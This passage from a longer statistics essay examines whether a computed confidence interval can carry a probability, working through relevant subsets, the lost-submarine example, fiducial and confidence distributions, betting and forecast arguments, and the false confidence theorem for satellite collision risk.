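Neyman accepted that several theories of probability could be equally sound even if they contradicted one another. He noted that under Harold Jeffreys' theory, a statement about the Londoners' income could have any probability from 0 to 1. So the 0-or-1 argument persuades only people who share Neyman's definition of probability.

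The argument also seems to rule out probabilities that most people accept. If someone has tossed a coin and covered it with a hand, the coin already shows heads or tails, yet most people would still put the chance of heads at one half. They can see nothing that distinguishes this toss from any other, so the long-run frequency is the obvious guide. With a confidence interval, however, they can see the data. Brewer points out that people can sometimes recognise a sample as atypical, and that the chance that its interval contains the true value may then be far from 95%.

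### Two draws from three numbers

A small example from Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, shows how this can happen. The parameter θ is an unknown whole number. Each of two independent draws is equally likely to be θ − 1, θ or θ + 1, and the interval runs from the lower draw to the higher one. There are nine equally likely pairs of draws:

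| The two draws | Number of pairs | Pairs whose interval contains θ |
|---|---|---|
| Differ by 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Differ by 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Are the same | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 7 |

If the draws differ by 2, they must be θ − 1 and θ + 1, so θ is halfway between them. If they differ by 1, one of them must be θ. If they are the same, they may both be θ − 1, θ or θ + 1, and the interval contains θ in only one of these three cases. The coverage is 7/9, or 78%, whatever θ is.

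If the draws are 3 and 5, the interval from 3 to 5 is a 78% confidence interval, but θ is certainly 4. If both draws are 3, the interval is the single number 3, and such intervals contain θ only a third of the time. A gambler who pays 78 cents, each time the draws match, for a ticket worth a dollar if the interval contains θ would lose about 44 cents per ticket on average.

### The lost submarine

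The same problem arises with continuous data. Morey and colleagues tell a story based on an example from Welch's 1939 paper, *On Confidence Limits and Sufficiency, with Particular Reference to Parameters of Location*. A 10-metre submarine has lost contact with its support ship. Its rescue hatch is exactly in the middle, at an unknown position θ along a line. Two bubbles rise to the surface, each equally likely to come from any point along the submarine, and the rescuers have one chance to drop a rope as close to the hatch as possible.

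Each bubble must be within 5 metres of the hatch, so if the bubbles are d metres apart, the hatch must lie within 5 − d/2 metres of their midpoint, m. If the bubbles are 0.5 metres apart, the hatch could be anywhere in a 9.5-metre stretch, but if they are 9 metres apart, that stretch is only 1 metre long, because the bubbles must have come from near opposite ends of the submarine.

Four statisticians on board each propose a procedure with 50% coverage:

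- **Fixed width:** m ± 1.46 metres. The midpoint falls within 1.46 metres of the hatch half of the time.
- **Between the bubbles:** m ± d/2. Each bubble is equally likely to come up on either side of the hatch, so the two are on opposite sides half of the time.
- **Trimmed:** the interval between the bubbles, but without the impossible locations that it includes when the bubbles are more than 5 metres apart.
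- **Bayesian:** the middle half of the possible stretch, or m ± ½(5 − d/2). Under a flat prior, all possible locations are equally probable after the bubbles appear, so this is a 50% credible interval.

How often does each procedure succeed when the bubbles are a given distance apart? For a fixed d, the left bubble is equally likely to be anywhere from θ − 5 to θ + 5 − d. The midpoint is d/2 to the right of it, so it is equally likely to be anywhere within 5 − d/2 of the hatch. An interval that extends a distance h on each side of m contains the hatch when m is within h of θ. Therefore

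P(interval contains θ | d) = h / (5 − d/2), or 1 if h is larger than 5 − d/2

When the bubbles are 0.5 metres apart, the denominator is 4.75. The fixed-width interval has h = 1.46, so it succeeds 1.46/4.75 = 31% of the time. The interval between the bubbles has h = 0.25 and succeeds 0.25/4.75 = 5% of the time.

| Procedure | Length, bubbles 0.5 m apart | Success rate | Length, bubbles 9 m apart | Success rate |
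|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed width | 2.9 m | 31% | 2.9 m | 100% |
| Between the bubbles | 0.5 m | 5% | 9 m | 100% |
| Trimmed | 0.5 m | 5% | 1 m | 100% |
| Bayesian | 4.75 m | 50% | 0.5 m | 50% |

The interval between the bubbles is shortest when the rescuers know least about where the hatch is. It still has 50% coverage. The bubbles are more than 5 metres apart a quarter of the time, and the interval then always contains the hatch. The other three-quarters of the time, it contains the hatch in a third of cases on average.

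The trimmed procedure can give the same interval from very different data. Bubbles at 1 and 1.5 metres give an interval from 1 to 1.5, and so do bubbles at −3.5 and 6. An interval from bubbles spaced like the first pair succeeds 5% of the time, while one from bubbles spaced like the second pair always succeeds. Someone told only "1 to 1.5, 50% confidence" can't tell which kind of interval they have.

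Among procedures with the same coverage, Neyman preferred those that include false values less often. By this standard, the trimmed procedure is the best of the four at every false location, and the fixed-width procedure also does better than the Bayesian one. Morey and colleagues quote Welch's conclusion that the Bayesian interval was "not the best way of constructing confidence limits". That may be fair as a judgement of performance over many rescues, but it is little help to a crew whose bubbles came up half a metre apart.

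### Nested intervals of equal level

The submarine also shows the kind of contradiction Fisher feared. For bubbles at 1 and 1.5 metres, the trimmed interval runs from 1 to 1.5, the fixed-width interval from −0.2 to 2.7, and the Bayesian interval from −1.1 to 3.6. All three are 50% intervals, even though the first lies inside the second and the second inside the third.

If each interval had a 50% probability of containing the hatch, the hatch would have zero probability of being inside the widest interval but outside the narrowest. Nothing about the bubbles justifies this, and under the flat prior that probability is 45%.

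Trusting only the shortest interval doesn't solve the problem, because picking the shortest is a different procedure. A rescuer who calculates all four intervals and picks the shortest will find the hatch inside it only 33% of the time, averaged over all pairs of bubbles. The same interval would then have a 50% probability of containing the hatch under the procedure that produced it and a 33% probability under the rule that picked it.

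Morey and colleagues note that Neyman used nested intervals to show that giving a computed interval a probability is a mistake. Doing so leads to a contradiction, which he avoided by giving none of the intervals a probability.

### Relevant subsets

A computed interval belongs to many series of cases. The fixed-width interval for bubbles 0.5 metres apart belongs to the series of all fixed-width intervals, half of which contain the true value, and to the series for bubbles at that distance, of which 31% do. Both frequencies are correct. The reference class problem is the question of which series to use for a single case.

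In 1959 the statistician Robert Buehler proposed conditions under which a subset of the possible data shows that a nominal level is the wrong figure to bet on. In the version that Pawitan and colleagues use, a recognisable class R of data sets is a relevant subset for a procedure with level γ if there is a fixed margin ε above zero such that

P(θ in C(X) | X in R, θ) ≥ γ + ε for every θ

or

P(θ in C(X) | X in R, θ) ≤ γ − ε for every θ

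Matching draws are a relevant subset for the 78% interval, because after a match the interval contains θ a third of the time, whatever θ is. Bubbles 0.5 metres apart are also a relevant subset for every procedure except the Bayesian one.

Many subsets that might look suspicious fail the condition "for every θ". Suppose an estimate x has a standard error of 1, the interval is x ± 1.96, and we consider only estimates more than 3 away from zero. If θ is 0, none of these intervals contain it. If θ is 5, about 97% do. Without some idea of θ, nobody can tell whether a large estimate makes the interval more or less trustworthy. Calculating the 74% at the start of this section required a prior for the same reason.

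The requirement also prevents the subsets from being too small. If R contains only the exact data observed, the success rate is 0 or 1, depending on θ, which is Neyman's answer.

Relevant subsets also occur with intervals in common use, such as Student's t interval for a mean when the spread of the data is unknown. Morey and colleagues cite work by Buehler and others from 1959 onwards showing that wider t intervals are more likely to contain the true mean. With 25 observations, a sample standard deviation 20% below the true one makes the interval too short, and such intervals contain the mean about 90% of the time. When the sample standard deviation is 20% too high, the intervals contain the mean nearly 99% of the time.

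The researcher doesn't know the true standard deviation and can't simply check which case applies. But there is still a recognisable class of data sets with a higher success rate. The simplest case is two draws from a normal distribution, for which the 50% t interval runs from one draw to the other. Consider only the pairs whose midpoint is no further from zero than 2.41 times half the gap between the draws. In this class, the interval contains the true mean at least two-thirds of the time, whatever the mean and the spread. (Zero has no special role here, and any other point would do if the researcher fixed it in advance.)

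### Conditioning on how informative the data are

Frequentists have their own remedy. They calculate coverage only over data sets that resemble the observed one in the relevant respect. *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (Cox, 1958) gives the standard example. A laboratory has two instruments, one much more precise than the other, and tosses a coin to decide which one will measure a quantity θ. The laboratory knows which instrument it used.

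Suppose the standard errors are 10 and 1. The obvious 95% intervals are x ± 19.6 for the imprecise instrument and x ± 1.96 for the precise one. But a statistician who wants the shortest average length, with 95% coverage over both outcomes of the coin toss, would choose roughly x ± 16.8 and x ± 2.7. These intervals contain the true value 90.6% and 99.4% of the time, which averages 95%, and they are about 10% shorter on average.

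Few people would want to use these intervals. If the laboratory used the imprecise instrument, the success rate is 90.6%, and the fact that the coin could have landed the other way doesn't improve it. The natural response is to condition on the instrument and require 95% coverage for each one separately.

The coin toss is an ancillary statistic, which is a feature of the data whose probabilities don't depend on θ. Such a statistic carries no information about θ by itself, but it can show how informative the rest of the data are. The distance between the bubbles is also ancillary, and so is the difference between the two draws from θ − 1, θ and θ + 1.

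Conditioning on the distance d resolves the submarine problem. For an interval centred on the midpoint to succeed 50% of the time at every distance, its half-width h must be ½(5 − d/2), which gives the Bayesian interval. A frequentist can therefore recommend the same interval without a prior. In the other example, conditioning on whether the draws match replaces the 78% with 100% when they differ and 33% when they match.

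One problem with conditioning as a remedy is that it can mean giving up the procedure that performs best overall, as in the two-instrument and submarine examples. A statistician who follows Neyman's theory and cares only about long-run performance has no obvious reason to accept intervals that are longer on average.

There may also be no suitable ancillary statistic, as with the t interval. The sample's standard deviation shows something about how trustworthy the interval is, but its distribution depends on the population's unknown spread, so conditioning on it does not give a known success rate.

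There can also be more than one ancillary statistic to choose from. Suppose a survey estimates how strongly smoking and left-handedness are associated in a population where the census has established how common each is. The number of smokers in the sample is ancillary because its distribution depends only on the known share of smokers. The number of left-handed people is ancillary for the same reason. But the two numbers together are not ancillary, because how they vary together depends on the association being estimated. A frequentist can condition on either number and may get different results, but has no general rule for choosing between them.

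Pawitan and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that conditioning on a single ancillary statistic leaves no relevant subsets if that statistic captures everything the other ancillary statistics could add. Morey and colleagues know of only two general ways to avoid the contradictions. One is to refuse to give a particular interval any probability, as Neyman did, and the other is to condition on all of the observed data, as Bayesians do.

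### How far the examples affect everyday intervals

The submarine problem is artificial. Its bubbles can only come from within the length of the craft, so two well-separated bubbles rule out almost every location. Most real measurements have no such sharp limits, but some intervals in ordinary use have similar faults.

Some computed intervals are visibly wrong once the data are in. After a perfect score, the textbook interval for a test score shrinks to a single point at 100%, which is wrong for every underlying accuracy below 100%. Perfect scores are therefore in effect a relevant subset in which the interval has a success rate of zero. The particle physicists' upper limit of −0.70 is another example of a visibly wrong result.

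Morey and colleagues found a less obvious case in psychology. Researchers who compare several groups often report the proportion of variation in the data explained by differences between the groups. A standard confidence procedure for this proportion excludes every value that a significance test would reject. In a hypothetical experiment with three groups of ten people and very similar group averages (F = 0.18, p = 0.84), the 68% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.01. Data from 30 people can't determine the proportion as precisely as this narrow interval suggests, and a 68% credible interval under a standard prior is much wider.

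If the averages are slightly more alike, the test rejects every possible value and the interval is empty. When the groups don't differ at all in the population, this happens to 2.5% of 95% intervals. An empty interval can't contain the true value, but the procedure still has the correct coverage because empty intervals count among the 5% that are allowed to miss. The procedure's developer has warned against judging precision by the interval's width when one end is stuck at zero, which happens to the 95% interval whenever the p-value is above 0.025. Morey and colleagues easily found published papers that reported such intervals without comment.

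The most common intervals are much less prone to this problem. Pawitan and colleagues show that intervals such as x ± 1.96, for a normal estimate with a known standard error, have no relevant subsets. The same holds approximately for most estimates from large samples. Student's t interval does have relevant subsets, but it approaches the normal interval as the sample grows and the estimate of the spread becomes more reliable, so the problem mainly affects small samples.

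With such intervals, the data give someone without a prior no reason to expect a success rate other than 95%, much as with the covered coin. Some statisticians argue that this is enough to give the computed interval a probability. Neyman's 0-or-1 argument would still apply, because it depends on θ being a constant, not on how well the procedure behaves.

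## Can one be 95% sure of a computed interval without using a prior?

An estimate of 3 with a standard error of 1 gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.04 to 4.96. Neyman refused to say that this, or any other computed interval, had a 95% probability of containing the true value. Statisticians and philosophers have tried to justify saying so without using a prior. Their arguments work best in simple cases like this one, but each depends on a judgement about which information is relevant to the interval, and that judgement partly takes the place of a prior.

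### Fisher's fiducial argument

Ronald Fisher made the first attempt in 1930. For a normal estimate x with a standard error of 1, his argument goes like this:

1. The error of the estimate, x − θ, follows N(0, 1) whatever θ is. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a pivot.
2. The error is therefore below 1.645 in 95% of repetitions: P(x − θ < 1.645) = 0.95.
3. Rearranging the inequality gives P(θ > x − 1.645) = 0.95.
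4. The researcher observes x = 3 and puts it into the formula: P(θ > 1.355) = 0.95.
5. Other percentages give other limits, and together they make up a whole probability distribution for θ, which is N(3, 1).

Fisher called the result the fiducial distribution, from the Latin word for faith. Neyman could accept the first three steps, which only describe the coverage of a one-sided limit. Zabell (1992), in *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument*, finds the original argument "virtually indistinguishable" from Neyman's approach.

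The two men disagree at step 4, where Fisher keeps the 95% after x has become a fixed number. His case is strongest when nobody knows anything about θ beforehand and x contains all the information in the sample. The researcher then seems to have no way of telling whether an estimate of 3 is too high or too low. If seeing the 3 reveals nothing about the error, the error should still follow N(0, 1).

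But under every proper prior, an estimate carries information about its error. Suppose θ comes from a prior with variance V. Since x is θ plus an independent error with variance 1, the correlation between x and its error is 1/√(V + 1), which is always positive, so high estimates tend to be too high. With the N(0, 1) prior, the expected error of an estimate of 3 is 1.5. The correlation disappears only in the limit of an infinitely wide prior, which is the flat prior.

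Fisher could reply that he used no prior, flat or otherwise. Dennis Lindley made this reply harder to defend in 1958. As Pawitan and colleagues recount, he showed that a fiducial distribution equals a Bayesian posterior only if some change of scale turns the problem into a location problem. In other problems, no prior chosen before seeing the data would produce the fiducial distribution.

Fiducial distributions also go wrong when people calculate with them as they would with ordinary probabilities. Charles Stein gave the classic example in 1959. Suppose researchers estimate 100 quantities, each with a standard error of 1, and want the sum of the squares of the true values, which is 100. Random error makes each squared estimate 1 too large on average, so the squared estimates add up to about 200. The fiducial distribution then spreads each true value around its estimate with a variance of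 1, which adds another 100. The resulting distribution for the sum is centred near 300 with a standard deviation of about 32, so a 95% interval taken from it would almost never contain the true sum.

In 1956 Fisher offered a new defence of step 4. He held that a probability applies to a single case if nobody can recognise a subset of cases with a different frequency. According to Zabell, the crucial argument rested on an intuition that Robert Buehler and A. P. Feddersen proved false in 1963 by finding such a subset for Student's t interval.

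Fisher later admitted that he did not yet understand what fiducial probability does. Dawid (2020) concludes in *Fiducial inference then and now* that the argument is unambiguous and self-consistent only under very limited conditions. Hampel (2003) is more sympathetic in *The proper fiducial argument*, but defends only Fisher's first papers on the subject. Hampel sees them as the first attempt to connect frequencies with degrees of belief, and places them in a theory that gives a claim an upper and a lower probability instead of a single one.

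### From a frequency to a single case

People who put the covered coin's chance of heads at one half rely on the fact that half of all tosses come up heads. They are making what philosophers call a direct inference, from a known frequency in a class to a probability for one of its members. In *The Basic Bayesian Blunder*, the philosopher Henry Kyburg contrasts this with inverse inference, which goes from a sample to the population and relies on Bayesian principles.

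Kyburg thought that direct inference could support many of the conclusions that seemed to need a prior. Whatever proportion of a population has some quality, roughly 95% or more of all possible samples of 1,000 people give a proportion within 3.1 percentage points of it. A pollster's random sample is one of these. If nothing marks it out as unusual, the pollster can be 95% sure that it is among the accurate ones, and so that the population's proportion is within 3.1 points of the sample's. The argument uses no prior about how common different populations are, and it would give Bowley the kind of answer he wanted from Neyman.

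David Lewis's Principal Principle (1980) supports the same step. It requires a person's degree of belief to match the known chance of an event:

P(A | the chance of A is x) = x

Lewis made an exception for people with other evidence about how the event turned out. For example, someone who has glimpsed the coin after the toss should no longer give heads a probability of one half.

This exception causes trouble for confidence intervals, because a researcher who has computed one has also seen the data. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out that even the best interval by Neyman's standards can contain every value that the data still allow. This happens with the trimmed submarine interval when the bubbles are far apart, so it would be absurd to be only 50% sure of the interval in that case. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher who defends Neyman's approach, replied that a confidence level was never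 meant to measure what the researcher knows after the trial. Her reply defends Neyman's theory, but accepting it means giving up the step that direct inference needs, from the confidence level to how sure the researcher should be of the computed interval.

Vos and Holbert (2019), in *Frequentist Inference without Repeated Sampling*, argue that a frequentist probability can describe a single random draw, such as one lottery ticket, without imagined repetitions. But they still say that the 95% in a confidence interval describes the procedure, not the specific interval.

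Supporters of direct inference can answer Seidenfeld by choosing a better reference class. Hans Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics are available. For the submarine, that means all pairs of bubbles the same distance apart, which gives sensible answers. But the rule runs into two problems that Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, describes as longstanding:

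- **Uninformative frequencies.** A narrower class is always available, such as all intervals with exactly these endpoints. Its success rate is either 0 or 1, and nobody knows which. A rule that preferred this class would never produce a 95%, so there must be some principle for ignoring it.
- **Gerrymandered classes.** Someone could group the new interval with 99 old ones that are known to have missed. At most 1% of this class succeeds. The class is plainly contrived, but it is hard to say in general which classes are.

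Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, also argues against Reichenbach's rule. When the estimate is 3, the difficulty is whether that value affects the probability that the interval contains the true effect. Someone who knows that true effects follow N(0, 1) will think it does and will put that probability at 74%. Someone without a prior has to judge the 3 irrelevant, as Fisher did at step 4.

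### Confidence distributions

A confidence distribution keeps Fisher's curve but makes a more modest claim for it. For an estimate T with observed value t, it is

C(θ) = P(T ≥ t | θ)

This is a one-sided p-value calculated for every possible θ. When the estimate is 3, the curve is the same N(3, 1) as before. Its middle 95%, from 1.04 to 4.96, is the 95% confidence interval. Its middle 50%, from 2.33 to 3.67, is the 50% interval, and other levels work the same way. The share of the curve below zero is 0.13%, which is the one-sided p-value for an effect of zero. The definition requires only that C, calculated at the true θ, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 over repeated data sets, which ensures the right coverage at every level.

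Tore Schweder and Nils Lid Hjort, the best-known advocates of confidence distributions, interpret them as "epistemic probability", probability that expresses what someone knows. Without using a prior, a scientist could then be 95% sure that the interval contains the effect and 99.87% sure that the effect is positive, and both figures would have guaranteed long-run accuracy.

The guarantee doesn't extend to quantities calculated from the curve. Martin (2017), in *A mathematical characterization of confidence as valid belief*, discusses the ratio of two means. Suppose the means are 0.1 and 0.001, so their ratio is 100, and a study estimates each with a standard error of 1. The joint confidence distribution gives each mean a normal curve around its estimate. The 95% interval for the ratio calculated from these curves almost never includes 100. If both estimates are zero, for example, it runs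 from about −13 to 13. Martin adds that any procedure with the right coverage for such a ratio must sometimes produce unbounded intervals, which can't be combined into a proper probability distribution.

Another objection, from Pawitan and colleagues, is that correct coverage doesn't rule out relevant subsets, as the 78% interval for two draws from θ − 1, θ and θ + 1 shows. Schweder and Hjort's definition therefore can't guarantee that a confidence level is a sensible degree of belief after the data are observed.

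### A price that nobody can exploit

Pawitan and colleagues propose a betting test for a person's confidence in a computed interval. They call the confidence "epistemic" if the person could use it as a betting price without being exposed to a Dutch Book, which is a set of bets that guarantees them a loss.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch Books to argue that degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability. Their two-person version isn't strict enough here. Suppose both draws are 3. Someone who buys or sells a ticket on "the interval contains θ" at 78 cents to the dollar, and a ticket on the opposite at 22 cents, is consistent. An opponent who knows that such intervals contain θ only a third of the time can expect to win in the long run, but can't be certain of winning this bet.

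The new version adds a betting market whose well-informed players have noticed that the draws match, so the market price is 33 cents. An outsider can buy the ticket there for 33 cents, sell it at once for 78 cents and keep the difference, whatever θ turns out to be. If the draws had been 3 and 5, the outsider would have bought at 78 cents and sold in the market for a dollar. The 78% fails the test because it ignores information that others can use.

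To find prices that pass, Pawitan and colleagues build a confidence distribution that uses the full likelihood. They start with a simple statistic that gives valid confidence intervals and divide its confidence density (the height of the confidence curve at each θ) by its likelihood. They call the result the implied prior. Multiplying it by the likelihood of all the data gives the full confidence density:

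full confidence density ∝ implied prior × likelihood of all the data

For the two matching draws, this gives a confidence of one third that θ is 3. For the normal estimate, the confidence density and the likelihood are the same curve, so the implied prior is flat and the confidence in x ± 1.96 is 95%.

Their main theorem is that, under some technical conditions, no relevant subset exists when an interval's confidence is calculated this way. The proof resembles the averaging identity. Suppose intervals with confidence γ had a success rate of at least γ + ε in some class of data sets, whatever θ is. We can divide the class into pieces so small that the implied prior hardly changes within each one. In at least one piece, the success rate must still be at least γ + ε. We then average this rate over θ, weighted by the implied prior. Grouping the cases by parameter gives an average of at least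 γ + ε, but grouping them by data set gives almost exactly γ, because every interval holds a share γ of the confidence. If the pieces are small enough, these two results contradict each other.

If the estimate also contains all the sample's information about θ, the confidence equals the coverage. For x ± 1.96, both are 95%. A researcher can then offer 95 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the computed interval contains θ, and nobody with the same data and statistical model can consistently exploit that price.

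One objection is that multiplying a likelihood by a prior is just Bayes' theorem. Pawitan and colleagues reply that the implied prior comes from the statistical model and the need for correct coverage, not from anyone's opinion, and that it can depend on the data. For normal data whose standard deviation equals their mean, the implied prior is 1/θ. In their simulations, this prior reproduced the exact conditional p-values, while a flat prior did not. They also point out that a Bayesian with consistent beliefs can still lose to the market.

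The reply shows that the implied prior has a different origin, but the 95% still depends on what people know. If traders learn that effects in the field follow N(0, 1), the ticket on the interval from 1.04 to 4.96 will fall to 74 cents, and anyone still offering to pay 95 cents can expect to lose money. To deal with this and with the reference class problem, Pawitan and colleagues assume that all the players have the same data and model and no other information. Their result therefore covers researchers who know nothing about θ from elsewhere, or who have agreed to set that knowledge aside.

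The absence of relevant subsets doesn't single out the 95% either, because credible intervals under any proper prior also have none, as G. K. Robinson proved in 1979. The additional demand for correct coverage is what singles out the implied prior. The theorem also doesn't cover Student's t interval, and it covers discrete data, such as test scores, only approximately. When there are several equally good ancillary statistics, the authors accept that the market may not settle on a single price.

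### Confidence as a forecast

Scott Lee, of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, assigns no probabilities to θ in two papers from February 2026. In *Confidence as Forecast*, Lee (2026) asks what number a statistician should give if someone were scoring their predictions of whether intervals contain the parameter.

The Brier score is a standard way to grade such predictions. It is the squared difference between the forecast q and the outcome, which is 1 if the interval contains θ and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For a 95% procedure, the expected score is

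0.95 × (1 − q)² + 0.05 × q² = 0.0475 + (q − 0.95)²

A forecast of 0.95 has an expected loss of 0.0475, the lowest of any constant forecast. Always forecasting 1 has an expected loss of 0.05, and always forecasting 0 has one of 0.95. Lee compares the forecast of 1 with Neyman's instruction to state that θ lies between the limits, though he accepts that Neyman may not have meant it as a forecast. Forecasting 1 is only slightly worse than forecasting 0.95 under this scoring rule, but under the logarithmic score, another standard rule, its loss is infinite the first time it is wrong.

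Lee (2026) answers the 0-or-1 argument in the companion paper, *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, by pointing out that the same mathematical model contains both the 0 or 1 and the 95%. Conditioning on the full data gives 0 or 1, and conditioning only on the fact that someone used the procedure gives 95%. A person who has just computed 1,000 intervals and wants to know how many contain their parameters needs the 95% to arrive at 950, because saying that each interval's probability is 0 or 1 gives no usable number.

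Lee's argument shows that 0.95 can be a reasonable figure to give after the data are in. But 0.95 is only the best constant forecast, and constant forecasts can be poor. For the medical test from earlier, forecasting 0.95 for every result has an expected loss of 0.0475. A forecaster who knows that 1% of the population is ill would give 0.16 for a positive result and 0.9995 for a negative one, with an expected loss of 0.0085.

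Lee's own medical example also relies on a prior. A doctor has a flu test that detects 75% of cases and correctly clears 98% of people without flu. Lee calculates that a patient who tests positive has an 81% chance of having flu, and argues that it would be strange for the doctor to say only that the patient either has it or doesn't. But the 81% assumes that 10% of the patients tested have flu. If 1% did, the chance would be 27%. The example therefore supports using posterior probabilities more than it supports using coverage as the probability for a single case.

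Lee allows forecasts to change with the data. If the success rate depends on some feature of the data in the same way for every θ, forecasting that rate gives a better expected score than forecasting the constant. Lee calls this a very strong assumption that usually won't hold, and recommends the nominal level when it doesn't. For an estimate of 3, the forecast therefore stays at 95%, because any other forecast based on the size of the estimate would do better for some values of θ and worse for others.

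The submarine example meets the condition, but it also brings back the reference class problem, because two different success rates can apply to the same interval, and both hold wherever the hatch is. Suppose the bubbles are 2.5 metres apart, so the trimmed 50% interval is 2.5 metres wide. Someone who conditions on the distance between the bubbles will forecast a 33% chance that the interval contains the hatch, while someone who conditions on the interval's width will forecast 50%. The second forecast is higher because bubbles 7.5 metres apart give an interval of the same width, and that interval always contains the hatch.

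Here we can choose between the forecasts by their scores. In Lee's simulations, forecasts based on the distance between the bubbles did best, with an average loss of 0.12, compared with 0.17 for those based on the interval's width and 0.25 for always forecasting 0.5. The distance gives better forecasts because it contains more information than the width, which can be calculated from it. Conditioning on the distance also removes the contradiction between the nested intervals, because the wider ones then get higher forecasts.

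But one feature doesn't always contain the other, as with the two ancillary statistics in the survey of smoking and left-handedness. Lee says he isn't trying to solve the general problem of choosing among refinements. His advice to condition on new information only when it reduces uncertainty doesn't help when two features both reduce it in different ways. Scoring rules reward the right frequency within a class, but we can't always use them to choose the class.

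### The false confidence theorem

The arguments so far have all been for treating 95% confidence much like a probability. In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (2017), Balch, Martin and Ferson argue that no probability distribution can safely express what we learn from data about a fixed quantity. Their criticism applies to fiducial distributions, confidence distributions and most Bayesian posteriors.

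It grew out of a practical problem. Operators who track two satellites want to know whether they will collide. Let R be the combined radius of the two objects and S the standard error of their estimated separation in each of the two directions that matter. The usual method puts a normal curve around the estimated separation and calculates the probability that the true one is less than R. This probability is highest when the best estimate is a direct hit, and even then it is only

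1 − exp(−R²/(2S²))

If S is ten times R, the result is 0.5%, so the operators will always be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, even when they are about to collide. If the tracking gets worse and S rises to 100 times R, that minimum confidence rises to 99.995%, so worse data appear to make the satellites safer. Such ratios are common, because satellites are metres across while their positions are usually uncertain by hundreds of metres.

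Operators know to act on collision probabilities well below 50%. A team at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center treated anything above 0.044%, or about 1 in 2,300, as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated that this threshold would catch a head-on collision 91% of the time when S is 10 times R, 65% of the time when S is 20 times R, and never when S is more than about 34 times R. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, the probability can't exceed the threshold until the uncertainty falls below about 170 metres.

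They attribute this to the rule that probabilities must add up to 1. Poor data are a good reason not to believe strongly in a collision. But under this rule, any belief withheld from "collision" goes to "no collision", even though the data don't support that either.

The theorem applies to any method that turns data into a probability distribution for θ with a density of finite height. Whatever the true value of θ, there is a false claim about it to which the method will give a probability of at least 95% in at least 99% of data sets. The same holds for any other two percentages below 100%.

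The proof uses a range around the true value that is too narrow to hold much probability, so the claim that θ lies outside it is false but gets a high probability. If the true value is 2 and the distribution is N(x, 1), as in the earlier examples, the range from 1.94 to 2.06 never holds more than 5% of the probability, wherever x falls. The false claim that θ lies outside this range therefore always gets at least 95%.

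Many statisticians find this unimpressive, since nobody would ask whether θ avoids a tiny range around its true value. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, concedes that it is in a sense "obvious" that such claims exist, and tries to identify more worrying ones. Suppose an object is exactly 1 unit from the origin on a flat map, and the estimate of its position has a standard error of 1 in each direction. Under a flat prior, the claim that the object is more than 1 unit away gets a probability above 60% for every possible data set, even if the estimate is at the origin. The claim is only just false, but its probability is always this high because there is more area outside the circle of radius 1 around the origin than inside it.

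Claims that divide the possible values with a straight line are safe in this setting. For a single normal mean, a flat-prior posterior gives 95% or more to the false claim "θ is greater than its true value" in only 5% of data sets. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, also find the worst cases among products and ratios of several parameters. In one example, the true means are 0.1 and 0.01, so their ratio is 10, and each mean has a standard error of 0.1. In nearly every simulated data set, the posterior puts less than half its probability on a ratio between 2 and 18.

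The theorem's implications for Bayesians depend on the prior. Like coverage, the theorem concerns repeated data sets with the true θ held fixed. In the medical test, this corresponds to looking only at people who are ill. A Bayesian can reply that most close approaches are not collisions, just as most people who take the test are well. If the prior matches the actual mix of approaches, 99.5% of those given a 99.5% probability of safety will be safe. The few real collisions are among the exceptions, and the sensible response is to weigh the small probability of a collision against the enormous harm it would cause, or to get better tracking data.

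Balch and colleagues allow for this reply, noting that a posterior may itself count as a frequency if its prior is based on real frequencies. Their warning applies most strongly when the prior is a default, such as a flat one, and there is no actual mix of cases for the posterior to match. Large samples don't fully remove the problem, because the theorem holds for any sample size, although the narrow ranges in its proof usually shrink as the data improve.

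### Belief that doesn't have to add up

Balch and colleagues propose a different standard, taken from work by Ryan Martin and Chuanhai Liu, rather than concluding that confidence is meaningless. Under this standard, a method is valid if, for every α, it gives any particular false claim a belief of 1 − α or more in at most a fraction α of data sets. With α = 0.05, for example, no false claim may get a belief of 95% or more in over 5% of data sets.

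Confidence intervals meet this standard if we give 95% belief to any claim that is true throughout the 95% interval, and no belief to other claims. A false claim can then get 95% belief only when the interval misses θ, which happens at most 5% of the time. For satellites, Balch and colleagues would draw a region around each estimated position, extending four standard deviations in every direction, and act whenever the two regions come close enough for a collision. This caps the risk of missing a real collision at about 0.23%, however poor the tracking is. It also produces more alarms, but operators with a few days to spare can collect more data before acting.

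Martin's 2017 paper builds a finer version from p-values. The plausibility of a single value of θ is its two-sided p-value. The plausibility of a claim is the highest p-value among the values that would make it true, and belief is calculated from the opposite claim:

belief in A = 1 − plausibility of "not A"

The table applies this to an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 1.

| Claim | Belief in the claim | Belief in its opposite | Flat-prior probability of the claim |
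|---|---|---|---|
| θ is between 1.04 and 4.96 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| θ is between 1.04 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.475 |
| θ is above 0 | 0.997 | 0 | 0.999 |
| θ is outside 1.94 to 2.06 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.97 |

In the first row, someone can be 95% sure of the computed interval without using a prior. But the second row shows that this 95% can't be split between the two halves of the interval, as a probability could. Neither the claim that θ is in the lower half nor its opposite gets any belief, because the data leave both fully plausible. The claim in the last row is false if θ is 2, and it gets much less belief than posterior probability.

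Martin argues that people already use confidence intervals in much this way, as sets of values that are believable because a reliable method produced them. The approach also avoids the failures with ratios and sums of squares. The plausibility of a ratio of 100 is that of the most plausible pair of means with that ratio, so probability doesn't build up around wrong values just because more pairs produce them.

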